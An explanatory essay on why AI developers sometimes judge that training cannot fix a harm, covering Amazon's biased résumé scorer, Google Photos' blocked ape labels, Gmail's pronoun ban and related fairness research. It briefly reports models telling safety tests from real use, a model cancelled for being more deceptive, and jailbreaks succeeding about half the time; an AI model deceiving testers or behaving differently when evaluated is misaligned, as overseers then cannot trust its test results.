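# When AI developers decide that training cannot make a capability safe

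## What a training fix is, and what it means to say that none will work

In the mid-2010s, a team at Amazon built software to score job applicants' résumés, but it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports, citing people who knew the project, that Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to that word, but that this did not guarantee they wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. Amazon closed the project.

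When an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves harmfully, its developers usually try to change what it learns, by collecting better data or training it further. Sometimes a developer concludes that no such change will work, and instead removes the capability, cancels its release, or gives it only to approved users. A capability is anything a system can do, such as label a photo, infer an emotion or find a software flaw. These decisions have affected capabilities ranging from small consumer features to the hacking skills of the most advanced models. To judge them, a reader needs to know something about what training can change in a model, and what the developer thought it could not change.

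### How training shapes a model, and how developers try to repair it

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Training starts with arbitrary parameter values and gradually adjusts them so that the model's output for each example moves closer to what the developer wants. Amazon, for example, trained models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. According to Dastin, the models in effect learned to favor men, though nobody at Amazon had written a rule against women.

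Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in two stages, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in huge collections of text. It can then continue a passage but is not yet much use for any particular job. Post-training uses smaller, more specific datasets, such as instructions paired with good answers.

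A training fix is an attempt to remove a harm by changing what the model learns during training. The simplest kind is a data fix. The developer adds examples of people or situations the old data barely covered, changes the proportions between groups, corrects labels, or removes examples. For language models, removing examples can mean filtering dangerous material before pretraining. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes early evidence that filtering works better against complex harmful abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. The datasets are also so large that developers can hardly be sure they have caught everything.

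Fine-tuning trains the finished model further without changing the original data. The developer may give the model examples of good answers to imitate. Another common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes in steps. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. The developer then adjusts the language model to make answers with high predicted scores more probable, limiting each adjustment so that the model keeps its command of language. Developers also write attacks on their own models and train the models to refuse them.

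Fine-tuning of this sort mostly changes what a model tends to do with its knowledge, and can leave the knowledge itself intact. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who had ten tries got past the safeguards about half the time. If the tries were independent, a success rate of about 7% per try would produce that figure. Fine-tuning can also change behavior it wasn't meant to change. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice about unrelated subjects.

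Unlearning is training meant to erase knowledge from a model. Ordinary training takes small steps, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the model's error and η for the size of the step. A common kind of unlearning, gradient ascent, changes the minus to a plus for the examples the model should forget, so its error on them grows. The survey *SoK* (2025) concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge more than erase it, since the knowledge can come back under hostile prompts or after a little further training on harmless related data. More durable methods exist, but *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) found that they reduce efficiency, stability and performance on harmless tasks. Even *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes a more durable method, warns against trusting unlearning as a complete guarantee.

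In practice, developers combine several of these. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards, OpenAI credits the model's better behaviour to changes ranging from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning.

### Outside safeguards and kinds of withdrawal

An outside safeguard leaves the model unchanged. The developer blocks a particular output, filters prompts or answers, monitors use, or sets rules about who gets access. The model can still do the harmful thing, so the protection lasts only as long as the safeguard is in place. Developers often add outside safeguards to training fixes, and sometimes a single measure combines both. For example, OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests when an outside safeguard, the company's own flag, marks a user as possibly high risk.

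A withdrawal goes further by removing a capability from use or cancelling its release before the public gets it. Removal may be permanent, or it may be a pause that the developer means to end once some condition is met. In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's release after it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

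Restricted release is a different decision because approved users can still use the capability. A developer may also do none of these things. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the company strengthened its protections and released the model broadly. "Critical" is a capability threshold at which OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards.

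It is hard to tell a permanent removal from a pause when it is announced. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) collects cases of abandoned AI systems, many of which later came back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, dropped facial analysis but kept the rest of its screening algorithm.

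### Five claims behind "training cannot fix this"

A developer who says that training cannot fix a harm may be making any of five claims, and good evidence for one may not support another.

Developers who say that no training fix will work may mean that they tried and failed. The evidence is then a record of what the team changed, how often the harm occurred before and after on the same test, and how often it still occurs (the residual failure rate). One failed attempt proves little. The case is much stronger if the team can explain why the next attempt would fail too. The data may, for example, be full of proxies, which are features that carry information about another feature, as the name of a women's college reveals gender. Such claims can also become outdated as methods improve. Bengio and colleagues tracked attacks whose success rate was high but had been falling from model to model.

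Amazon's people made a weaker claim to Dastin, that the edit may have worked but nobody could be sure. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95% confidence). After three thousand clean tests, the rate could still be one in a thousand, which at a million uses a day means a thousand failures daily. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, and Fattahi (2026) points out, in a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use. A developer who relies on this argument should state what failure rate it could accept and why no practical test could establish that rate. Otherwise the argument would rule out every large model, because nobody can guarantee how any of them will behave.

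Sometimes there is no correct answer to train towards. One practitioner in Chappidi and Singh's survey abandoned work at an early stage on a system for spotting high-risk labour operations. A full set of reliable labels was hard to get, and the practitioner suggested using vessels named in news reports or a list of illegal fishing instead. The developers of an algorithm meant to predict criminality from photographs finished developing it before they abandoned it. To argue that training cannot work for this reason, a developer has to show that careful, well-informed people cannot agree on the labels, or that the input does not contain the fact in question. It is not enough to show that there is no single right answer. Safety, politeness and tone have none either, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, and developers get round this by training on people's comparisons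 between answers. That works for politeness because people's judgements are a large part of what politeness is, but it doesn't work for criminality, because raters' opinions of a photograph don't determine whether the person in it is a criminal.

Other harms would remain even if the model made no errors. One way to find them is to ask who would still object to such a model. Error rates can't show these harms, so the evidence has to be an account of what the product does when it works, and to whom. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms and distinguishes repairing a system from abandoning it. Some critics, for instance of software that forecasts crime for the police, object to the system's existence, and making it more accurate would not address their objection. But asking people for consent, or handing a choice back to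 the user, may remove a harm of this kind without abandoning the model.

Finally, a fix may destroy the useful capability along with the harmful one when the capability is dual-use, meaning that its useful and harmful uses draw on the same knowledge or skill. Bengio and colleagues give the example of coding, which is valuable in ordinary work but also helps people attack computer systems. Testing whether a fix must destroy both requires measuring how much of the harmful ability remains and how much of the useful ability is lost, repeatedly, as the fix gets stronger. If at some setting the harmful ability falls a long way and the useful ability hardly falls at all, the claim that training cannot separate them is false. A partial loss of usefulness may be acceptable, but a company that sells the useful capability has an interest in describing that loss as total.

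### Withdrawals that do not count

A withdrawal is relevant to what training can fix only if the developer considered a training fix and rejected it because it believed training could not make the capability safe. This excludes products that companies drop because they cost too much, sell badly or break a law. It also excludes systems that are repaired and return after an update, and the removal of bad examples from a dataset, which is a data fix.

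It also excludes a case from July 2026 that looks relevant at first. On 7 July Meta launched an image generator called Muse Image, which let users name a public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into a new picture. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), the feature covered any adult's public account, Meta did not notify the person, and anyone who objected had to opt out. Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* describes a reporter who put a colleague's face on a pirate in under a minute, which the colleague didn't know until someone told her. Privacy advocates, a talent agency and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA protested. On 10 July Meta updated its launch post, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), to say that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available.

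Three accounts of the feature Meta removed differ from Meta's own. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, says the feature was available for a week, but by Meta's dates it was three days. The Identity Theft Resource Center says Meta pulled Muse Image from Instagram entirely. According to Meta's updated post, which still advertises Muse Image effects for Instagram Stories, the company removed only the option to name accounts. The law firm CMS, in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), describes the concern as training on public posts, whereas Meta says people named accounts as references for the images they were generating.

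So the model did what Meta had built it to do. Meta told Axios that it had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people, but the complaint was about consent. A flawless model would have drawn the same complaint, because the harm lay in the feature's design. Neither Meta nor the critics Axios quoted talked about retraining. The union wanted a "clear and conspicuous opt-in", Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. Meta could have met that demand with a new access rule and no change to the model. It dropped the feature instead, and did not say whether the removal was permanent. Training was never a candidate remedy, so the episode is not evidence about the limits of training.

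### What the public record leaves out

Most known withdrawals came to light because they became scandals. Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 in which someone had abandoned an AI system. In 85% of those, the system was already in use. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91, and resource constraints (money, staff or computing power) in only four. They then surveyed practitioners, who reported 17 projects that they had abandoned or thought their organisations should have. Ethical concerns played a part in three of these, resource constraints in nine, and technical trouble during development in 14. The survey was small and its respondents volunteered, so the proportions are rough, but the difference between the two sets of results is large enough to matter.

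The reasons developers give also deserve some suspicion. When Stanford took down its language model Alpaca, which critics had faulted for misinformation, the spokesperson's public statement mentioned only the cost of upkeep, according to Chappidi and Singh. More often, organisations probably cite the harms and leave out business motives. Johnson and colleagues relied on public material for their 40 cases and suspected that organisations had further motives, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial forecasts. At Amazon, bias was one problem, but Dastin's sources said the tool was also recommending unqualified people almost at random.

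Nobody can work out from the known cases how often training fixes fail, because a bias that engineers find and train away before launch seldom makes the news. Evidence about the newest models comes largely from their developers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

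## Amazon's résumé scorer: bias that returned by other routes

### What Amazon built and what it edited

Amazon wanted software that could take a hundred résumés and pick the best five to hire. One of the five people who described the project to Dastin called such software a "holy grail". The work began in 2014, and the team in Edinburgh grew to about a dozen people. The software was meant to search the web for promising candidates and rate each from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products.

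The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from the résumés Amazon had received over ten years. The models learned to give little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as programming languages, and more weight to verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models penalised résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges, which Dastin's sources did not name.

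Amazon edited out these penalties, but it disbanded the team by the start of 2017 after executives lost hope for the project. One source said that Amazon still used a "much-watered down version" of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. Another said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

### Why deleting a word does not delete what it reveals

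If a company's past decisions favoured men, a model trained to predict those decisions will give weight to gender. If the developer deletes gender, the model will instead give weight to other résumé features that differ between men and women, because those features now predict the decisions best. Deleting the most obvious of them leaves others that carry much of the same information.

An invented example shows how much bias can survive the removal of gender from the data. A company has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, all equally good. Its managers invited 60% of the men and 30% of the women to interview, ignoring the wording of their résumés. The developer deletes gender and keeps only two words. "Executed" appears on 80% of the men's résumés and 20% of the women's, and the percentages are reversed for "volunteered". Within each gender, the two words occur independently. The model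 scores a résumé by the share of past applicants with the same combination of these words who were invited.

| Words on the résumé (invented data) | Men | Women | Invited | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "executed" only | 640 | 40 | 396 of 680 | 58% |
| both words | 160 | 160 | 144 of 320 | 45% |
| neither word | 160 | 160 | 144 of 320 | 45% |
| "volunteered" only | 40 | 640 | 216 of 680 | 32% |

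The average score is 53% for the men and 37% for the women. The managers' gap was 30 points, and the model reproduces 16 of them even though it was never given anyone's gender. If the developer also deletes "executed" and retrains the model, "volunteered" alone still produces a gap of 11 points.

Every score in the example equals 30% + 30% × *p*, where *p* is the probability, given the words, that a man wrote the résumé. Two words give only a rough estimate of *p*, but thousands of words can bring it close to 0 or 1 for most résumés, and the gap then rises back towards the full 30 points.

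Real résumés contain many such words. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, studied 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms. They matched men and women with similar skills, degrees and experience, and trained classifiers to guess gender from the text. They scored each classifier by how often it could tell a randomly chosen woman from a randomly chosen man, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.85. After they removed names, hobbies and gendered words such as "waitress", it still reached 0.75, and a more capable language model reached 0.82 on the same text. One of that model's strongest clues was "wellesley", the name of a women's college.

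Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted more and more of the strongest clues. After 10,000 deletions, the language model's gender score was still 0.72. After 40,000 it fell to 0.54, close to guessing, but by then a second model, which predicted whom the firms had called back, had become useless. The second model's performance did not drop until the gender score had fallen to about 0.7. These results probably overstate how well deletion works, because they did not retrain the gender classifier after each round, and a retrained one might have found clues that the old one had not used.

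*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) found a similar problem in classifiers trained to guess people's occupations, using a dataset of 397,340 online biographies. It compared how often the classifiers recognised men and women who did the same job. Removing first names and pronouns narrowed the differences without hurting overall accuracy. The remaining differences still tended to disadvantage whichever gender was rarer in the occupation, so a recruiter using such a tool to search for people in a male-dominated job would find a smaller share of women than work in it. The paper compares this to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender.

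### Balancing the data or constraining the gap

Most of Amazon's résumés came from men. Balancing the data can help a model that has seen too few women to learn what a strong woman's résumé looks like, but it doesn't correct biased decisions. The invented example has as many women as men, and the gap still appears.

A label is the answer that a model learns to predict. Dastin does not say what Amazon's labels were, but Parasurama and Sedoc take them to be past hiring decisions. If the people who made those decisions were biased, a model that predicts them well will be biased too. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes how extreme this can get. If 80 of 100 women who look good enough on paper deserve an interview, and a manager wrongly rejects 40% of those 80, only 48 of the 100 count as successes in the data. A model that gives everyone the more common answer will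 then reject all 100.

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) proposes undoing the bias by giving some training examples more weight than others. In the two-word example, giving each invited woman a weight of two and each rejected woman a weight of four-sevenths raises the women's invitation rate to 60%, which closes the gap. But this correction is right only because the men and women in the example are equally good by assumption. The method assumes that an unbiased true label lies behind each recorded one, and that the biased decision-maker was otherwise trying to be accurate. Nobody can check either assumption from the decisions alone.

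Another option is to constrain the model to treat the two groups alike by some measure, such as accepting the same share of each group's recorded successes. Blum and Stangl prove that a well-chosen constraint can recover the right model even from heavily biased data, and *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the result to more kinds of data. But the proof assumes a simple form of bias, such as the manager rejecting deserving women at random. The model can then learn from the women who got through, because they resemble the ones who did not. This wouldn't work if the manager mostly rejected mothers, for example, because the women who got through would be unrepresentative.

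Constraining the score gap creates a different problem, because the law may forbid an employer to use gender when it scores a candidate. Some methods therefore use gender during training, to push the model towards equal results, but withhold it during scoring. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, tried this on 2,000 simulated candidates. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged about 11 years for the men and five for the women. The constraint pushed the model to use long hair, which was more common among the women and irrelevant to the job, as a proxy for gender. This nearly closed the hiring gap, but some short-haired women lost jobs that an unconstrained model would have given them, and some long-haired men gained jobs.

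Lipton and colleagues also prove that separate cut-offs for men and women would reach the same target at least as accurately. This would openly treat candidates differently by gender, and whether the law allows that is debated.

Even when a gap constraint works, it controls only how many women score well, and which women those are still depends on the old decisions. The usual accuracy test compares the model with those same decisions, so it will count some corrections as mistakes. Amazon could have used later job performance as the label instead, but it had performance records only for people it had hired, and managers' ratings can also be biased.

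### Whether Amazon's judgment was right

Dastin's sources claimed that nobody could be sure the edits were enough. Of the five claims a developer may be making, this is the one about verification. The research on proxies shows that the worry was reasonable. With 500 models and 50,000 terms, the team had 25 million pairings of model and term to check, before considering combinations of words. But this doesn't prove that no fix existed.

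The team could have compared the scores of similarly qualified men and women without inspecting every term, and decided in advance how large a gap it would tolerate. Dastin mentions no such limit and gives no figures for the gap before or after the edits.

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) divides the indirect effect of gender or race on a résumé's score into a part that runs through qualifications, such as education and experience, and a part that runs through proxies, such as name and address. The two parts can cancel out, so an overall gap of zero between groups does not prove that a tool is fair. Someone also has to decide what counts as a qualification, and a word like "executed" would be hard to classify.

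Retellings overstated the reported reason. Meyer (2018), in *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, wrote that the team had decided it was "impossible" to stop the system from finding new ways to discriminate. Meyer was summarising Dastin's article, but Dastin did not report this.

A source at Amazon gave The Verge a different account in October 2018, saying that the company had eventually fixed the gender bias, had used the program only in trials, and had dropped it for several reasons. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) gives a similar account without naming a source, and adds that the tool never returned strong candidates. Amazon officially stated that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but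 never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Both statements can be true if looking at the recommendations does not count as using the tool to evaluate candidates.

The reporting can't settle whether the bias was gone, because both articles rely on anonymous sources and neither contains a test result. Dastin had five sources, so the basic story is fairly secure: the models marked women down, Amazon edited the models, and the results were poor in other ways too. The Verge relied on one person at Amazon, which had an interest in playing the story down. The two accounts may not conflict, since "fixed" could mean only that the known terms no longer affected the scores, which Dastin's sources would accept.

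They do agree that bias was not the only problem. If the tool really was recommending people almost at random, it had little value, and Amazon could have closed the project without deciding whether more training would remove the bias. The case is therefore good evidence that deleting terms is not enough, but it does little to show that nothing else would have worked.

Amazon went back to automated screening. On an undated page about its hiring tools, Amazon says that for some roles machine learning moves candidates forward without waiting for a recruiter to review their résumés, while recruiters review everyone else's. It says it studies each tool before launch and monitors the results by gender and race, but it publishes no figures there. It also doesn't say there whether these tools are based on any part of the abandoned one. Still, monitoring results is a more practical standard than the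 guarantee that the earlier team reportedly lacked.

### Bias in language models that screen résumés

Employers can now give résumés to a general-purpose language model that was never trained on their own hiring decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested how such models treat men and women. They took about 6,000 real American job postings, invented pairs of candidates who differed only in name and gender, and asked each model whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended interviewing men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Of the 12 newer models in the gender test, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap.

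Gao and colleagues think that changes in post-training explain the reversal, but they did not test that explanation, and only one of their models dates from before 2024. If they are right, developers trained away the old bias, but most of them overcorrected.

Bias can also enter through a résumé's wording, not only through the name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate salaries and varied the wording of 300 résumés separately from the name and pronouns. With the name and pronouns fixed, stereotypically male descriptions, such as "technical lead" in place of "people manager", raised the estimates by 1.0% to 2.9% in all four models, whether the prompt described a regular recruiter or a senior expert. This is similar to the effect of "executed" in Amazon's scorer. However, the models were small or fairly old, and some of the wording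 could be relevant to a job.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models could also infer race from a college affiliation on an anonymised résumé. Telling the models not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but not when the prompt included realistic details such as a company's description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Race and gender never appeared in the models' written reasoning.

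Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' internal state during use, which requires no retraining. They located the direction *u* that separates, for example, male from female candidates in the numbers *v* that a model computes as it reads. They then replaced *v* with *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*, where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups, so that every candidate had the same value along that direction. The gaps fell below 2.5 points, and the models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge. They found the direction using a separate set of synthetic examples, but the edit also reduced bias from college affiliations, so nobody had to list the colleges first. They tested the edit only for differences between Black and White candidates and between male and female candidates. An employer would still have to measure the remaining gaps and look for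 others.

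## Google's photo labels, email pronouns and images of people: two blocks and a pause

Amazon lost little by closing its résumé scorer, which was also bad at finding good candidates. Google's problem was with popular products that failed in one offensive way. It kept Google Photos and Gmail but blocked certain words in them. It switched off images of people in its Gemini chatbot and brought them back about six months later.

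### The missing apes in Google Photos

Google Photos recognises what is in users' pictures, so people can search for "dog" or "lake" without labelling anything themselves. In 2015, soon after Google released the app, software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and blocked the label. An engineer who handled the response said Google was also working on "longer-term fixes", according to Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018).

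The obvious longer-term fix was better data. In the New York Times article *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023), two former Google employees blamed training data with too few photos of Black people, and said too few employees had tried the app before its launch. Other companies' software had similar gaps. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes a 2018 audit in which commercial programs identified the gender of lighter-skinned men almost perfectly but got more than 30% of darker-skinned women wrong.

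More than two years after the incident, Wired tested Google Photos on 40,000 images that included many animals. Searches for pandas and poodles worked, but "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned no results. Google confirmed that it was blocking those four words. "Baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked, and so did "capuchin" and "colobus" if the user left off the word "monkey". Wired also uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas, and could find some of them by searching for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". In a third test, on more than 10,000 photos used in facial-recognition research, searches such as "black woman" returned black-and-white pictures.

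In 2023, The New York Times tested four companies' photo apps with a much smaller collection, 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats, kangaroos and most other animals, but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys in the collection. Apple Photos missed the same animals, and a search for "gorilla" found only pictures containing the word, such as one of Gorilla Tape. Amazon Photos returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft OneDrive found no animals.

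Users could search for baboons and orangutans in 2018, so Google seems to have widened the block since then. A spokesman told The New York Times that the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

The block may well still be in place, but the evidence since 2023 is weak. Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* describes it as still in place "nearly a decade later" but doesn't mention a test. Google has since added Ask Photos, a search feature that uses Gemini. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that it struggles to find a monkey at the zoo, but also that it fails at other simple searches. Google still seems to block some words in Photos. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) doesn't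 mention apes, but it describes a user who got no results for "cannabis", even in the older search, and found the pictures by typing "hemp".

### How rare the error would have to be

The label was far more insulting than an ordinary mistake. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) traces comparisons between Black people and apes back to the thirteenth century and describes their use to justify slavery, colonialism and the Nazi genocide. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label "at least for a while". She said that with billions of users, even a glitch that affects one person in a billion will surface.

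According to *Ask Photos* (Selier, 2024), people upload more than six billion photos to Google Photos every day. The other figures here are assumptions, because the real ones are not public. Suppose that 5% of the photos (300 million a day) show a Black person, that one in 10,000 shows an ape or monkey, and that the software finds every real ape. The table gives the results for three assumed error rates, meaning the chance that a photo of a Black person gets an ape label.

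| Assumed error rate | Insulting labels a year | Correct ape labels for each insulting one | Clean test photos needed to confirm the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 110,000 | 2,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,100 | 200,000 | 300 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 11 | 20 million | 30 billion |

The last column uses the rule that after *n* tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To confirm a rate as low as one insulting label a year, Google would need to test three years' worth of photos of Black people without a failure.

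Nobody would see most of these labels, because they appear only when people search or browse. But Google said in 2024 that nearly half a billion people search in Photos every month. If users saw only one insulting label in a thousand, the first row would still mean about 110 incidents a year.

A large number of uses doesn't justify a block by itself, because it multiplies the useful labels as well. Let *s* be the share of photos that show a Black person, *p* the error rate and *H* the harm of one insulting label. Let *g* be the share of photos that show an ape and *B* the benefit of labelling one correctly. The block does more good than harm when

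*s* × *p* × *H* > *g* × *B*.

The number of photos appears on both sides and cancels out. In the first row of the table, the block is right if one insult is worse than losing 2,000 correct ape labels. Many people would accept that, since losing a label usually means scrolling a little longer. In the last row, one insult would have to be worse than losing 20 million correct labels, which is much harder to defend.

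Scale does matter if a single public case harms people beyond those in the photo. Mitchell thought it could: "It only takes one mistake to have massive social ramifications." The important figure is then the chance of at least one error, which is about 1 − e^(−*λ*), where *λ* is the expected number of errors. Even at one error in 100 billion photos, *λ* would be about 1.1 a year and the chance about 67%. One case can also badly damage a company's reputation, while correct ape labels do almost nothing to improve it, so the company has a reason to keep a block for longer than its users would want.

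### What users lose

The benefit *B* is small for most people, because they can scroll through their photos or search for "zoo". It is larger for someone with thousands of wildlife photos, and larger still for a blind person who relies on software to find and describe pictures.

Google Lens identifies things in photos. When The New York Times tested it, the app suggested a dog's breed but did not name a gorilla, chimpanzee, baboon or orangutan, and displayed similar pictures instead. A sighted person can work out the answer from those pictures, but a blind person may get nothing from them unless they come with useful text. Neither Wired nor The New York Times tested the apps with blind users, so the size of this loss is unknown.

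Google could have reduced the harm by telling users about the block. A search that returns "no results" implies that the collection contains no such photo, and a blind user has little chance of finding out otherwise. A message saying that the app doesn't label apes would at least be honest, and it wouldn't risk insulting anyone.

The block also hides the system's mistakes from users. Google pointed Wired to a feature for reporting wrong labels, but users can't report a label that the app never displays. The New York Times noted that Google had worked on the technology without letting users judge the results.

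### Whether the block still rests on evidence

Computer vision has improved greatly since 2015. Given a picture of a gorilla, Lens displayed pictures of other gorillas, which suggests that Google's software could recognise the animal by 2023. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, speculated to The New York Times that Google and Apple could now tell primates from people but feared that a mistake would damage their reputations.

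How well software recognises gorillas in photos of gorillas is weak evidence of how often it mistakes a person for one. Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, measured this kind of mistake in models that match pictures with words. They cropped faces from videos of more than 5,500 people in seven countries and had each model choose from about 1,000 labels, including "people", "face" and many animals. They counted a result as harmful if most of the model's top five labels were apes, monkeys, pigs or cockroaches. On average, this happened for 72.9% of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of people with lighter skin.

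BLIP-2, a newer model that did better on standard vision tests, had rates of 44.5% and 6.7%. Its ratio between the groups was worse than average, but it made fewer harmful errors in both, and the number of errors matters more than the ratio when deciding about a block. All of these rates are far higher than a photo app's would be, because the test used cropped faces and almost every available label was for something other than a person. The models are also old. Still, 245 people got harmful labels in every one of their videos. If errors concentrate on particular people like this, a low average rate could hide repeated insults to the same person.

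More training data may not help if the data contain the same insult. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* found dehumanising depictions of Black people among images labelled "gorilla" in LAION, a very large public dataset.

Similar errors have occurred in other products. According to a person who worked at Google at the time, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, years after the Photos incident, and the company fixed the problem before launch. PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025) describes how Apple's app labelled the writer's grandmother, a Black woman from Ghana, as a dog. Apple's app had found no apes in the 2023 test, so blocking ape words evidently doesn't protect people from other insulting labels.

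Google therefore had good evidence for the block in 2015, and later research gives some reason to keep worrying. But its 2023 statement compared a benefit with a risk and gave no figure for either. Google could measure the risk by running the ape labels on volunteers' photos, without displaying them, and counting the mistakes. Finding no mistakes in 30 million photos of Black people would put the error rate below about one in ten million. Whether that is low enough is a matter of judgment, but Google could announce in advance what rate would end the block. Otherwise the block could stay in place however much the models improved, without anyone having checked whether it was still needed.

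Google could also try a narrower block, showing an ape label only when a separate model finds no person in the photo. If the first model makes one error in a million and the second misses one person in a thousand, the combined error rate is one in a billion if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since a dark or blurred photo may cause errors in both models, and both may have been trained on data with too few Black people. Google would therefore have to test the two models together to measure the combined rate.

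### Smart Compose and the investor

Google blocked gendered pronouns in Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence as the user types, before the public had seen a mistake. Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*, a Reuters report from November 2018, describes how a Google researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week" that January and the software suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Google then banned the pronouns, and according to Mashable, the ban was already in place when Smart Compose launched in May.

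In *Gmail Smart Compose*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain how the system works and report a matching bias, in which it suggests "her" for a nurse. The model learned from billions of emails which words tend to follow which. As the user types, the system builds several possible continuations one word at a time, keeps the most probable, and shows the best one if its confidence score is high enough. It can drop unwanted words during this process. The ban is therefore a safeguard outside the model, which can still associate investors with men.

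Paul Lambert, Gmail's product manager, told Reuters that a team of about 15 engineers and designers had tried several workarounds, but that none was free of bias or worthwhile. Lambert did not say what the workarounds were or how often each failed. Privacy rules barred everyone on the project from looking at the training emails, so the team could not correct them by hand. It could still have changed them automatically, for instance by swapping "him" and "her" in half of them.

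That would not have been enough. Suppose 80% of the investors whom Gmail users meet are men. A model that always suggests "him" will be wrong 20% of the time, while a model trained on the swapped emails will suggest "him" and "her" equally often and be wrong 50% of the time. The second model no longer favours men, but it misgenders more people. No amount of training can teach a model to tell an investor's gender from a sentence that doesn't indicate it.

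Even a fairly accurate fix would have made many errors. If Smart Compose made 100 million suggestions a day, 1% of them with a gendered pronoun, a model that chose the right gender 95% of the time would still have been wrong 50,000 times a day. The writer can ignore a bad suggestion, so the person it misgenders will usually never know, and each error does much less harm than labeling a person an ape. But Lambert considered gender "a big, big thing" to get wrong, and the ban affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have suggested something. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen Gmail's engineering, told Reuters that "the only reliable technique we have is to be conservative."

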